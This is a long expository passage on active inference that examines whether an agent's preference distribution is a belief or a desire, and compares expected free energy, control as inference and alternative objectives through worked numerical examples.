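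Those who treat preferences as predictions have two main reasons. The first is that the softmax formula defines a prior over plans. Before it acts, the corridor agent gives the right-hand door a probability of 0.74, and in the theory this number is its belief about what it will do. On this reading, to prefer a course of action is to expect to follow it. The second reason comes from physics. Da Costa and colleagues identify an agent's preferences with its steady-state density, the distribution of states to which a persisting system returns after a disturbance. The states an agent prefers are then also the ones it usually occupies.

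Junker and colleagues disagree, and their article *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* makes the fullest case for reading C as a desire. The Humean view, associated with the philosopher David Hume, is that explaining an action requires both a belief and a desire, and that no desire reduces to a belief. They divide predictive processing, the wider family of theories in which the brain minimises prediction error, into two branches. In the optimistic branch, stubborn predictions of good outcomes drive action, as in the glucose example. In the preference branch, the agent ranks plans by expected free energy. They think that both defenders and critics of the theory have tended to treat the two branches as one.

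On their account, a state is a desire because of its role in the system around it, so C can be a desire even though it is formally a probability distribution and the literature calls every such distribution a belief. They find that the agent uses C as a benchmark for plans, as a chess player compares the position a move would bring about with the position she would like to reach. They also find that the agent's beliefs about how its surroundings work do not determine C. The standard models contain equations for updating A and B from experience, but few have any for C.

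Junker and colleagues give the example of an agent whose C favours red over blue, in a world whose colours it doesn't yet know. It explores, finds blue everywhere, and correctly concludes that its world is blue, which it records in A as the expectation of seeing blue at each location. Its C hasn't changed, so it still prefers red. They call it a Humean creature because it can learn one thing while continuing to prefer another. This is a thought experiment, but the agent's behaviour follows directly from the equations, provided that nothing in the model updates C.

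The two branches also describe self-control differently. A dieting agent that acts through optimistic predictions has to persist in predicting that it won't eat the cake. A dieting agent that ranks plans can accept that cake would satisfy its taste for rich food and still choose something else, because it gives the dieting plan more weight. The second description is closer to how dieters usually describe their situation, though that is weak evidence about the mechanism.

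Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022) reach a similar conclusion from within the formalism. According to Junker and colleagues, Smith and colleagues identify terms in the expected free energy that play the role of desires in everyday psychology, including the requirement that the world change to fit them. Smith and colleagues hold that this remains true when one describes the organism with the free energy principle. Junker and colleagues go further and think that an agent also needs a way of revising its preferences that differs from ordinary Bayesian updating.

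If the free energy principle means that every persisting system has a mechanism that minimises free energy, and no such mechanism can include desires, then the desert landscape follows. If it means only that every persisting system can be described as if it minimised free energy, the mechanism inside can be of any kind, including one with desires. Junker and colleagues point out that a modeller can use expected free energy without accepting the principle at all.

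The corridor example supports the Humean reading. If C were the agent's belief about what it will see, the agent would believe both that it will see red 90% of the time and that it will see red 50% of the time. The prior over plans is a better candidate for a belief, because the agent will go right with probability 0.74. But the agent computes that probability from C, so explaining why it expects to go right still requires mentioning what it wants. Proponents now apply the word "belief" to the result of the calculation, but C still functions as a value in the input.

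Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024), in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, trace part of the confusion to notation. Many papers write the preferences as P(o), which is also the standard symbol for the marginal likelihood, the probability the world model gives an observation. The two differ in almost every model. The marginal likelihood changes as the agent gathers evidence, while the preferences usually stay fixed.

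Treating them as the same has a drastic consequence, which Champion and colleagues prove in the appendix to a later version. Suppose a theorist puts the preferences into the joint distribution over states and observations, and assumes two things: that states produce observations in the same way with and without the preferences, and that an observation supports the same conclusion about the state with and without them. By Bayes' rule,

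P(s | o) = P(o | s) P(s) / P(o)

P(s | o, C) = P(o | s) P(s | C) / P(o | C)

The left-hand sides are equal by assumption, and P(o | s) cancels, so P(s) is proportional to P(s | C). Both distributions sum to 1, so they must be equal. The agent would then prefer each state exactly as much as it expects it. Champion and colleagues find this problem only in older presentations of active inference. They avoid it by using two explicit distributions, a forecast of the future and a target for it.

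The argument from physics still holds in a restricted form. Champion and colleagues accept that the marginal likelihood and the target may coincide for a system at its steady state. A healthy animal in its usual surroundings may be close to that state, but an animal in a famine is not. The distinction between wanting and expecting matters most when an animal's wants and expectations differ.

C also translates easily into a value, which is another sign that it is one in different notation. Torresan and colleagues write that specifying C "effectively corresponds to the design of a reward function in reinforcement learning". In one translation they cite, the probability of a state under C is proportional to the exponential of its reward. In the corridor, the reward for red would then be ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2 units, higher than the reward for blue. This makes active inference less distinctive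 than some of its advocates claim. According to Junker and colleagues, the theory must either have one kind of state and leave parts of motivation unexplained, or explain more and admit something like desire.

### How preferences affect what an agent learns

The contents of one table can affect the other even when the two are separate. Torresan and colleagues tested how different preference distributions affect agents that are still learning how their world works. The world was a three-by-three grid without obstacles, and every agent started in the top left corner with the bottom right corner as its goal. The agents could see which square they were on, but they had to learn B, the effect of each move. They also had to infer their own past actions, because they had no record of them.

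Each episode had five steps, and the agents planned four moves ahead. With four options for each move, there were 256 plans. Only the six plans with two moves down and two to the right, in any order, reached the goal.

The researchers varied the preferences in two ways. A hard preference put nearly all the probability on one square, whereas a soft one spread it over the squares according to their distance from the goal. The preferences also either stayed the same throughout or, with goal shaping, changed at each time step to mark out a path to the corner. Ten agents of each of the four kinds went through 200 episodes.

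| Preferences | Goal shaping | Agents reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | Yes | All ten in every episode from the 8th onwards |
| Soft | Yes | Slower to learn; below 100% in several episodes, even after the 17th |
| Hard | No | A drop at around episode 50, then at least 60% in most episodes |
| Soft | No | The same pattern with a deeper drop, but slightly more successes overall |

Without goal shaping, agents with soft preferences spent 15% of their time at the goal, and those with hard preferences spent 14.2%. The maximum is presumably about 20%, not 100%, because an agent that needs four moves to reach the goal can be there for only one of the five steps. A gap this small between groups of ten agents doesn't support much of a conclusion.

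The drop at around episode 50 happens because a plan the agent knows little about can have a lower risk than one it knows will reach the goal. If C puts 0.92 on the goal and 0.01 on each of the other eight squares, a step that certainly leads to a wrong square has a risk of ln(1/0.01), or about 4.6 nats. A step that is equally likely to lead to any of the nine squares has a risk of only about 1.9 nats. A familiar four-step plan that crosses three wrong squares before reaching the goal therefore has a total risk of about 13.9 nats, while an unfamiliar four-step plan that could lead anywhere has a total of about 7.6.

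Torresan and colleagues saw this in the agents without goal shaping, where some plans that failed became more probable than plans that worked. The agents still reached the goal most of the time because they chose the move with the highest total probability across all the plans that began with it, rather than simply following the most probable plan. That move was usually down or right. Trying unfamiliar plans also taught the agents where those plans led, so the risk term gave them an accidental incentive to explore. The problem did not arise with hard preferences and goal shaping, because the one plan that matched the marked path had the lowest risk.

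The agents with goal shaping performed better, but they settled on a single path and mostly ignored the other five, so their B matrices remained inaccurate for moves they rarely made. The agents without goal shaping made more mistakes but eventually found all six paths. Torresan and colleagues plot the distance between the learned and the true B matrices but don't summarize it in one number. They suggest that the agents without goal shaping would cope better if something blocked a path, but they did not test this.

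The rule that updates B does not include C, so the experiment is consistent with Junker and colleagues' claim that the two are independent. But C still affects the agent's beliefs, because it determines where the agent goes and therefore which evidence it collects. An agent with a strong and detailed preference can end up with a poor map of the places it has no reason to visit.

### Preferences that a likelihood rules out

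A further limit on independence concerns the relation between C and A. If preferences can cover either states or observations, a designer may want an agent to have both, and the two then have to agree. An agent that prefers certain states also prefers, by implication, the observations that those states tend to produce. In matrix form,

C_o = A C_s

where C_s is the preference over states and C_o the preference over observations. Every acceptable C_o is therefore a weighted average of the columns of A.

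Champion and colleagues give an example with two states and two observations, where each state produces its own observation with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4. Whatever the agent's preference over states, its implied preference for the first observation must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. A designer who wants 0.8 cannot get it from any preference over states, because the only solution assigns 2 to the first state and −1 to the second, and these are not valid probabilities.

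In the corridor, the steady lamp makes A an identity matrix, so any preference over colours corresponds to a preference over rooms. Suppose instead that fog lets the agent see the right colour only 85% of the time. Even an agent that wanted only red rooms would then see red at most 85% of the time, so the preference of 0.9 for seeing red corresponds to no preference over rooms.

The original 2024 version of the paper claimed that an agent "cannot have arbitrary prior preferences over observations". In the later version, Champion and colleagues limit this result to models that need preferences over both states and observations, or that rely on the mathematical equivalences between several ways of writing expected free energy. An agent that uses only one kind of preference can plan without difficulty. Preferences over states are always valid, but they are hard to specify when a neural network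 has learned its own states and nobody knows what they mean. A designer may then be able to specify preferences only over observations.

The result applies to Junker and colleagues' agent in the blue world. Once its A matrix maps every location to blue, every weighted average of the columns is also blue, so no preference over locations amounts to a preference for red. The agent can keep its C only as a preference over observations. If C assigns 0.9 to red and 0.1 to blue, every plan predicts blue and has the same risk, ln(1/0.1) or about 2.3 nats. The preference for red is still stored, but it doesn't affect the agent's behavior until the agent believes that some plan might lead to red.

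So the agent can go on wanting red, as Junker and colleagues argue, because a designer can store any C beside any A. But what a given C means for the states of the world depends on A, and it can change as the agent learns. If the agent sees the right colour 95% of the time, a preference of 0.9 for seeing red corresponds to a preference of about 0.94 for being in a red room. At 92% it corresponds to about 0.98, and below 90% no preference over rooms corresponds to it. If the preference is over states instead, the preferred room stays the same and the observations that go with it change. Someone who finds a stored preference of 0.9 for red needs to know whether it is about rooms or about what the agent sees. If it is about what the agent sees, they also need the agent's A matrix to work out which rooms it is trying to reach.

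## The view that one kind of state cannot be both belief and desire

An agent can keep preferring red in a blue world because it stores its preferences apart from its world model. Critics of the prediction-only view argue that any agent with goals needs this separation. Their claim covers unconscious states as well as conscious wishes. Yon and colleagues call a pattern of activity in a sensory system belief-like if it tracks what is probable, and a loss function in a reward system desire-like if it tracks what is valuable to the agent. They argue that a single prediction cannot track both.

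### The dark room

The best-known objection was already familiar to Friston by 2012. Sun and Firestone, in *The Dark Room Problem*, revived it in 2020. In outline:

1. The mind has one basic aim, which is to minimise prediction error.
2. A dark, silent room is so predictable that an agent inside it has almost no prediction error.
3. An agent with this aim would therefore find such a room and stay there.
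4. Humans and other animals tend to avoid such rooms, and find long stays unbearable.
5. So minimising prediction error is not the mind's one basic aim.

Hunger in a dark room is also predictable, so appealing to hunger does not solve the theory's problem. Sun and Firestone quote the philosopher Colin Klein, who says his brain could easily forecast his fate: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". An agent that cares only about accurate forecasts has no reason to avoid that outcome.

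Defenders reply that the dark room still produces prediction error, because surprise depends on the agent's model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes the entropy of an agent's states, or how varied they are, from their surprise under a particular model. A dark room looks the same at every glance, so the entropy is zero. But if the agent's model gives darkness a probability of only 0.01, each glance has a surprise of −ln 0.01, or about 4.6 nats. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* points out that humans have models like this, although a bat might not. *Is prediction error minimization all there is to the mind* adds that agents minimize average error over the long run. Staying in the room eventually produces error because people don't expect to be hungry, thirsty or lonely in the long run, and because a worried relative or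 the landlord will eventually knock on the door.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has since repeated the objection. A 2026 review of the textbook *Active Inference: The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* gives him the same answer, that one has to work out separately for each species and individual what would count as surprising.

This answer works only if the agent's model resists the evidence, as a precise glucose prior does. Suppose instead that the agent learns by counting, and its prior is equivalent to 100 glances, one of them dark. After 900 dark glances, the surprise per glance has fallen to about 0.1 nats, and the agent has come to expect darkness. Defenders therefore need optimistic priors here too. Critics can then object that a state is a desire, whatever it is called, if it favours a good outcome, ignores contrary evidence and makes the agent act until the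 outcome occurs.

Sun and Firestone raise a different objection, which they take from Noam Chomsky's 1959 attack on behaviourism. The psychologist B. F. Skinner held that reinforcement explains all behaviour. When Chomsky pointed out that people talk to themselves and make music in private, with nobody to reward them, Skinner answered that they reinforce themselves. Chomsky replied that this was either false or so flexible that it could explain anything. Sun and Firestone see the same problem with predictions about oneself. It is doubtful that people predict how long they will linger in rooms. But if every action counts as evidence that the agent predicted it, no behaviour could conflict with the theory.

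Van de Cruys and colleagues reply that their theory is testable, and that beliefs and desires are harder to define precisely. The second point is a fair criticism of everyday explanations of behaviour, but a weaker one of reinforcement learning and Bayesian decision theory, which represent probabilities and values separately. Junker and colleagues count the empirical success of these frameworks as some support for the Humean view.

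Agents that rank plans by expected free energy have another reason to leave the room. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) argue in *Curious Inferences* that minimising prediction error over the long term leads an agent to explore. Suppose an agent has no preference between darkness and light, so its C gives each a probability of 0.5. If it stays in the room, it is certain to see darkness, and the risk is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. If it goes outside, it is equally likely to find day or night, and it can tell which from what it sees. The risk and the ambiguity are then both zero, so it goes out with probability 0.67, and the entire advantage of going out comes from the information it gains.

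Curiosity does not explain every case, though. If C gives darkness 0.9, the same agent stays in the room with probability 0.60. Sun and Firestone also doubt that exploration explains rollercoasters, poetry or gifts to charity, since people don't do these things only to become better at predicting. An agent that ranks plans can have preferences for such things, but it then leaves the room partly because it wants something outside.

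### The hand and the mug

Yon and colleagues' main objection concerns what an agent can represent at one moment. When a person reaches for a mug, their argument is roughly this:

1. She perceives that her hand is still at her side while wanting it to be on the mug.
2. To keep track of the hand, a prediction has to give way to sensory evidence.
3. To move the hand, a prediction has to resist sensory evidence.
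4. Giving more weight to a prediction means giving less weight to the evidence that could change it.
5. So one prediction cannot represent both where the hand is and where she wants it.

They call precision "zero-sum" because of the trade-off in the fourth step, which no choice of weights avoids. If the hand is 30 cm from the mug, lopsided weights put the estimate near one or the other. Equal weights put it halfway between them, at 15 cm, which is neither where the hand is nor where the person wants it.

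*Active inference and speech motor control* applies the same objection to speech. Clare Press co-wrote both articles, so the second is not independent support, but its comparison with older theories of speech is useful. In one of these theories, state feedback control, the brain estimates the positions of the lips, tongue and jaw, predicts how they should feel and sound, and uses the prediction error to correct the estimate. It also compares the estimate with a desired state and uses the difference to produce motor commands. Because the estimate and the desired state are separate, a speaker can be right about where her tongue is while moving it somewhere else.

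The review's diagram of active inference has no box for the desired utterance, because the sound a speaker wants is one she predicts. If that prediction must be precise enough to move the mouth, the speaker should stop taking in what she hears while she talks, but people monitor their own speech and correct errors as they go.

One reply is that precision is zero-sum only between a prediction and the evidence that bears on it. The review describes how this might work in speech: a fixed prediction of how the muscles should feel drives the movement, while a separate prediction of the sound is revised to match what the speaker hears. Similarly, a person could see her hand at her side while a prediction in her spinal cord pulled it towards the mug. This answers the objection if the two predictions never have to agree. But a generative model normally derives both from one estimate of where the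 hand is, so the conflict recurs in that estimate.

The review also reports a different answer from Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022), who assign beliefs and desires to prediction errors at two levels. A lower-level error, between the expected and the current state, updates what the agent perceives. A higher-level error, between the outcome expected from an action and a desired outcome, drives the intention to act. This answers the objection, but it does so by storing a desired outcome separately from the expected one, much as state feedback control does. Yon and colleagues had said that they would welcome a step like this, but that it would make the theory less ambitious. Error minimisation would no longer unify everything, because animals with such a model would differ in kind from systems, such as viruses, that have no predictions about the future.

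Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, accepts the consequence that the critics consider absurd. He holds that people are conscious of a movement's sensations only before and after the movement, and that awareness during it would break a smooth reach into a series of jerks. He might be right about awareness, since many corrections to a movement could be unconscious. But Yon and colleagues' argument also applies to unconscious states, because a system that corrects a reach in mid-course has to use information about where the hand is, whether or not the person feels it.

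### Why a prediction should move anyone

Klein raised the problem of motivation in 2018. He noted that an agent can remove a mismatch between its prediction and the world by changing either one. The aim of minimising error does not favour changing the world, which is often harder, so a prediction, however confident, does not by itself explain why the agent acts. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, illustrate the point with a starving person who could avoid searching for food by no longer predicting that she eats when she is hungry.

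Van de Cruys and colleagues give two answers. First, predictions about the muscles are specially placed to produce movement, so a precise one leads to action through the reflexes. Second, the generative model contains expectations about when to act on an error and when to revise the prediction. The first answer does explain how a prediction can move a limb. The second is less satisfying, because it doesn't explain why a starving agent expects to act on its hunger, and an agent that expected to revise its prediction instead would be just as consistent.

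Klein also argued that predictions give an agent no way to rank its options, because choosing requires a measure of how good each outcome would be and a prediction carries only a degree of confidence. Junker and colleagues add that, without values, the agent would need a long list of conditional predictions about what it will do in each combination of circumstances.

Two equally precise predictions make the difficulty concrete. Suppose an animal predicts that it is at a feeding place 1 km to the east, and also that it is at a pool 1 km to the west. If both are Gaussian priors over its position μ, with precisions πf for food and πw for water, free energy is lowest at

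μ = (πf − πw) / (πf + πw)

where east is positive. With equal precisions μ is 0, so the animal goes to the midpoint and stays there, with neither food nor water. Andy Clark's answer to this kind of problem, as Kiverstein and colleagues report it, is that precision shifts as the animal's inner state and its surroundings change. Thirst would increase πw. But if πw is three times πf, the animal stops half a kilometre short of the pool, and at nineteen times it is still 100 m away. It reaches the water only if the prediction of food loses almost all its precision.

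A modeller can avoid the compromise by using one prior with two peaks. An animal that follows such a prior downhill in free energy walks to one place or the other. If the peaks are equal, it goes to the nearer one however thirsty it is, so for thirst to affect the choice, it would still have to raise the peak at the pool. If an agent instead ranks plans and both have the same expected free energy, it picks each with probability 0.5 and goes all the way to the place it picked. If it is thirstier, a C that favours water makes it more likely to choose the pool.

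Clark argues that rivals who believe in separate utilities are no better off, since they also have to explain why thirst makes water more valuable. They do, and their theories can have ties too. But a theory with utilities can represent an animal that is equally sure of finding food and water and wants only the water. A theory with precision alone has to use one number for both how sure the animal is of finding each and how much it wants each.

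Kiverstein and colleagues think that precision leaves something out even if the numbers are right. Smith and colleagues describe three agents who desire ice cream strongly, weakly and not at all, and explain the difference by the size of the prediction error between having no ice cream now and the preferred future with ice cream. Kiverstein and colleagues ask why an agent could not have a large error of this kind and feel no urge to act on it. They ask Clark the same question about a highly precise prediction.

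Their answer is affect, meaning a basic lack of indifference to one's own existence. They start from "first priors", a term from Allen and Tsakiris for predictions that the body will stay in the conditions it needs, such as a core temperature between 36.5 and 37.5 °C. Because these conditions are normally so stable, any deviation automatically gets high precision. The agent feels the deviation as a need, and this feeling helps set the precision of its other predictions.

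Kiverstein and colleagues extend first priors to habits and skills, because bodily needs can't explain why people take up life-threatening sports. A person who drinks coffee every morning has a first prior for doing so, which she can lose by giving up the habit. On their account, desire is more the experience of being drawn to act than a picture of a wanted outcome, as when a person steps back from a stranger in a lift before thinking about it.

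This explains why some errors feel urgent better than precision alone does. But it gives little support to the claim that goals are only predictions. On this account, an error moves the agent when it concerns something that matters to the agent, and a Humean would say that desires are what make things matter. Kiverstein and colleagues also identify first priors with Smith and colleagues' separate preference distribution, so the two groups disagree mainly about whether desires are representations in the brain.

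### Urges without expected benefit

Yon and colleagues argue that a theory of behaviour needs both belief-like and desire-like mechanisms. They point out that people with addictions crave a drug that they expect to be unrewarding, and that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder feel strong urges to do things that they believe will have no effect. If wanting an outcome were the same as predicting it, an urge should weaken when the person stops predicting any benefit, but in these patients it doesn't.

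Krupnik responds to the case of OCD with the example of compulsive handwashing. At first, the person washes because she both predicts and prefers clean hands. Washing briefly relieves her distress, and the relief makes the plan to wash more precise.

Everybody prefers clean hands, so Krupnik needs another reason why only some people wash compulsively. He proposes that patients are poor at "deferred action", the ability to hold off and consider doing nothing. In his account, they suppress the sensation of contaminated hands too strongly, start washing too readily, and tolerate distress badly. With repetition, washing becomes a habit that the brain predicts with high precision, both as a state and as a plan, even though the patient consciously tries to stop.

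Handwashing is a convenient example, because washing does clean hands. Yon and colleagues mean acts that the patient believes to be useless, such as tapping a door frame to keep a relative safe. Krupnik's account can cover these acts if the patient predicts relief from anxiety rather than safety for the relative. That prediction would be accurate, and the urge would no longer be a case of wanting without expecting any benefit. But this makes the account harder to refute, since nearly any repeated act brings some relief to someone anxious about not doing it.

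Krupnik uses the same ideas to argue that the dichotomy between belief and desire is unnecessary. He defines desire as a hierarchy of inferences. At the top is "raw desire", a conscious expectation of feeling better. Below it is affective charge, which rises when the agent reduces its prediction errors faster than expected and falls when it does worse than expected. Affective charge adjusts the precision of particular plans, and at this level raw desire becomes a desire for something specific. On this account, a person who wants a sweet basically wants to feel better, and the sweet is a means to that. Bacteria swim towards food without any of these levels, and Krupnik attributes motivation to them but not desire.

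On Krupnik's account, desire is a belief about the agent's own feelings. The account also covers depression, which Krupnik treats as the opposite disorder, where raw desire never becomes a plan. The account is mostly a proposal so far. Krupnik links raw desire to the default mode network, a set of brain regions active when people focus on themselves, but he acknowledges that there is no evidence that this network becomes active before a desire. As far as he knows, nobody has simulated deferred action.

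One of Krupnik's examples raises the problem of the hand and the mug again. A hungry person finds the fridge empty and decides to wait for lunch. Krupnik says that she updates her model at the level of raw desire, so that she predicts, and thereby desires, that she will feel worse for a while. It is more natural to say that she expects to feel worse and would like to feel better. Moving desire to the level of feelings changes what it is about, but the agent still needs a forecast and a separate wish.

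### Which objections reach both versions

The argument from the hand and the mug applies only to the optimistic branch, where the prediction that moves the agent is also its estimate of the world. An agent with a separate preference distribution, C, can want red more strongly without changing what it expects to find behind each door. The animal stuck between food and water is also a problem only for the optimistic branch, because an agent with a separate C ranks plans by their expected free energy.

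In the dark room, an optimistic agent leaves only if its prior resists everything it observes there, whereas an agent with separate preferences can learn that the room is dark and still want to leave. But Sun and Firestone's charge of triviality applies to both models. A modeller who sees someone dancing can write a preference for dancing into C as easily as a prediction of dancing into the world model. An economist can do the same with a utility function, so the remedy in each case is to set the numbers before observing the behaviour.

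Kiverstein and colleagues also direct their question about ice cream at both branches. In the preference branch, the softmax formula makes actions with low scores more probable but doesn't explain why the score should matter to the agent. Reinforcement learning has the same gap between a reward signal and a felt want, so this is a problem for computational theories of motivation in general.

The clinical cases are harder for the preference branch to explain than Yon and colleagues suggest. If a person expects no pleasure from a drug and takes it anyway, either her C favours the drug, in which case C does not represent what she enjoys, or something other than C, such as a habit, determines her actions. A theory with one kind of belief and one kind of desire faces the same choice. Addiction therefore supports separating wanting from expecting pleasure, but a complete account of it probably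 needs at least three kinds of state.

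## The view that the world model should stay free of goals

Critics of the prediction-only view want to separate belief from desire because they think minds do so. Engineers separate them so that either can be changed without changing the other. A delivery robot's map is still good when its destination changes, and if the map shows a street in the wrong place, the programmer can correct it without considering where the robot is going. Control as inference applies this division to probabilistic models. Like active inference, it treats actions as unknowns to infer, but it keeps the world model as accurate as the evidence allows and represents the goal with a separate variable.

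### A variable for doing well

The extra variable, O, is the optimality variable. There is one for each time step, and it equals 1 if the agent does well at that step. Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, give the usual definition:

p(O = 1 | s, a) = exp(r(s, a))

Here r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. A reward of 0 makes doing well certain, −1 gives it a probability of 0.37, and −3 gives it 0.05. Positive rewards would produce probabilities above 1, but according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a designer can shift any bounded reward below zero without changing the best policy. Because the probability is exponential in the reward, the probability of doing well at every step of a plan depends only on the plan's total reward.

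The agent assumes that O will be 1 at every future step and uses Bayes' rule to infer which actions it would then be taking. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) points out that this inference covers the agent's future observations as well as its actions.

The corridor agent can have the same preference for red under this scheme. Suppose the reward is ln 0.9 for red and ln 0.1 for blue, or about −0.11 and −2.30. The left door leads to a red room with probability 0.2, so its expected reward is −1.86. The right door leads to one with probability 0.6, so its expected reward is −0.98. The softmax formula then gives the right door a probability of 0.71, close to the 0.74 that the agent had under expected free energy. As with C, a designer can change the rewards without changing the forecasts.

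### The same preference inside the model

Active inference, as Millidge, Seth and colleagues describe it, represents preferences by making preferred observations more probable inside the model, without adding a variable. The agent therefore has a biased generative model, a single joint distribution over states and observations that is tilted towards what it wants. Millidge (2021), in *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, calls value "exogenous" when it enters through an extra variable and "endogenous" when it is part of the model. An agent that uses control as inference infers its actions from the assumption that it will have acted optimally, while an active-inference agent infers them from a strong belief that it will see desirable things.

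The preference distribution C turns into a biased generative model when a theorist multiplies it by the agent's beliefs about which state lies behind each observation:

p̃(o, x) = C(o) Q(x | o)

The tilde marks the tilt, and x is the hidden state. Suppose the corridor agent goes right, where the room is red with probability 0.6. Fog lets it see the true colour only 85% of the time. Its C still assigns red a probability of 0.9.

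| Probability that | Accurate model | Tilted model |
|---|---|---|
| the room is red | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| the agent sees red | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| it sees red, if the room is red | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| it sees red, if the room is blue | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| the room is red, if it sees red | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The two models agree in the last row because the formula does not change Q(x | o). An agent that has already seen a colour therefore draws the same conclusion about the room from either model. But the tilted model misdescribes the fog, since it makes a blue room more likely than not to look red. Champion and colleagues' proof implies that a tilted model must contain an error somewhere. Some theorists keep the sensor model accurate and tilt the prior over states instead, which makes the model wrong about the rooms.

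Millidge, Seth and colleagues describe active inference as "contaminating the veridical generative model with value-imbuing biases" ("veridical" means accurate). They say the model loses a degree of freedom because one distribution has to describe both the senses and the goal. To show this, they construct a version of active inference that puts the bias in the likelihood, p̃(o | s). If they set this likelihood equal to the probability of doing well, the objective becomes exactly that of control as inference in a world where the agent sees every state directly. The likelihood then represents reward, so nothing in the model describes what the agent's senses reveal about the state.

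Other researchers draw the line elsewhere. Adamiat, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, call active inference a form of control as inference. They built a controller for the mountain car out of simulated spiking neurons. The controller's model is a product of factors, including separate ones for the car's physics, its sensors and preferred future observations, so a designer can replace the preferences without changing the physics. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, similarly describe preferences as a fixed prior that inference conditions on but does not update. In both descriptions, the preference is a separate part of the model, as the optimality variable is, and the tilt appears only when the agent combines the preference with the rest of the model.

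### Which free energy belongs to the future

An agent that acts to minimise free energy needs a version of it for future observations. Most of the literature uses expected free energy. In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) argue that expected free energy is not the natural extension of variational free energy, and propose two alternatives.

They want the extension to keep two properties of variational free energy: reducing it improves the posterior, and it is an upper bound on surprise. To extend it into the future, they keep its terms, make them depend on a plan π, and average over the observations and states that the agent predicts. They call the result the free energy of the future:

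FEF(π) = E[ln Q(x | o) − ln p̃(o, x)]

In the same notation, expected free energy is

G(π) = E[ln Q(x | π) − ln p̃(o, x)]

The formulas differ only in the first term. The free energy of the future contains the posterior, which is the agent's belief about the state after the observation. Expected free energy contains the belief it held beforehand. On average, the difference between the two is the expected information gain, so

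G = FEF − expected information gain

The free energy of the future is an upper bound on expected surprise, just as ordinary free energy is an upper bound on present surprise. Expected free energy is normally lower than expected surprise, so minimising it does not force expected surprise down. Millidge and colleagues conclude that the drive to explore does not follow from minimising free energy into the future. Expected free energy includes that drive because its formula subtracts information gain.

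They also say that the free energy of the future discourages exploration. Whether it does depends on how the modeller tilts the model. If the modeller tilts the likelihood, information gain raises the free energy of the future, so an agent that minimises it has a reason to avoid information. If the tilted model is C(o) Q(x | o), the posterior cancels and the free energy of the future equals expected surprise, so the agent neither seeks information nor avoids it.

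Millidge and colleagues report two replies from defenders of expected free energy. One is a *reductio ad absurdum*. The free energy principle requires an organism to minimise free energy, and this applies to the internal states that determine its plans. An organism that did not expect to choose plans with low future free energy would therefore not be the kind of system the principle describes. That may well be true, but it does not settle which formula measures the free energy of a future the agent has not observed. The rival formula, called the free energy of the future, would fit the argument equally well.

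The other reply starts from a system's steady-state density. Physicists can define a Gibbs free energy relative to that density, and expected free energy follows from it as a special case. Millidge and colleagues answer that this doesn't explain why an agent should minimise the Gibbs free energy. They allow that a deeper connection may exist in continuous time, where the theory began, and say their argument is no objection to using expected free energy as an objective. Their result therefore weakens the claim that the theory derives curiosity from first principles, but modellers who simply want a curious agent can still use the objective.

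Their second proposal starts from the idea that an agent should bring what it predicts into line with what it wants. They call it the free energy of the expected future, and define it as the divergence between the accurate joint distribution and the tilted one:

FEEF(π) = D[Q(o, x | π) ‖ p̃(o, x)] = E[ln Q(o, x | π) − ln p̃(o, x)]

The accurate distribution splits into the prediction of the state and the prediction of the observation given that state, Q(o, x | π) = Q(x | π) Q(o | x). Substituting this gives

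FEEF(π) = E[ln Q(x | π) − ln p̃(o, x)] + E[ln Q(o | x)]

The first expectation is G. The second is the ambiguity of the plan with a minus sign. Therefore

G(π) = FEEF(π) + ambiguity

If the tilted model is C(o) Q(x | o), the free energy of the expected future equals the risk. The table compares the candidates in the corridor without the fog, giving their scores for the right-hand door with the steady lamp and with the flickering one. Lower scores are better. The last row is the score from control as inference, which Millidge, Seth and colleagues extended to agents that do not see the state directly.

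| Score | Steady lamp | Flickering lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Free energy of the future | 0.984 | 0.984 |
| Expected free energy | 0.311 | 0.984 |
| Free energy of the expected future | 0.311 | 0.311 |
| Control as inference | 0.984 | 1.657 |

Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley write that agents with their new objective will necessarily explore as agents with expected free energy do, because both scores contain the same information-gain term. This does not hold in the corridor, because the new objective also rewards unpredictable observations. The flickering lamp's bonus for unpredictability is exactly as large as the information the steady lamp would provide, so the agent is indifferent between the two lamps even though the flickering one provides no information.

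Control as inference and expected free energy both favour the steady lamp by 0.673 nats, but for different reasons. Control as inference penalises the flickering lamp for being ambiguous and does not reward the steady lamp for being informative.

The new objective turns into ordinary variational free energy once the observation has arrived, so one objective can serve for both perception and planning. Its proposers count this as an advantage. To get this result, they assume that an agent "cannot usefully desire things to be other than how they are" at present. That is reasonable for a planner, which can only change the future, but it leaves out goals about the present, such as those of a thermostat or a reflex.

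The proposal also requires an agent to have two models, because an agent whose only model was biased would have trouble working out where it was or what its actions would do. Millidge and colleagues give the agent an accurate model, learned from experience, and a temporary copy that it biases towards its preferences when it plans. They acknowledge that one could equally describe the agent as having one accurate model and a simple density of desired outcomes. Described that way, it is hard to distinguish from Junker and colleagues' Humean creature.

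### When inference assumes good luck

Control as inference can also mix goals with beliefs, even though it stores them separately. When an agent conditions on doing well, it changes the probability of everything its success depends on, including how the world will respond to its actions.

Suppose an agent chooses between two acts. The risky one pays 0 with probability 0.1 and −10 with probability 0.9, so its expected reward is −9. The safe one always pays −3. Exact inference scores each act by the logarithm of the probability of doing well after it:

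risky: ln(0.1 × e⁰ + 0.9 × e⁻¹⁰) = −2.30

safe: ln(e⁻³) = −3

The risky act has the higher score. If the agent gives both acts the same prior probability, it takes the risk with probability 0.67. Bayes' rule also yields the agent's belief about what will happen if it takes the risk and does well:

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × e⁻¹⁰) = 0.9996

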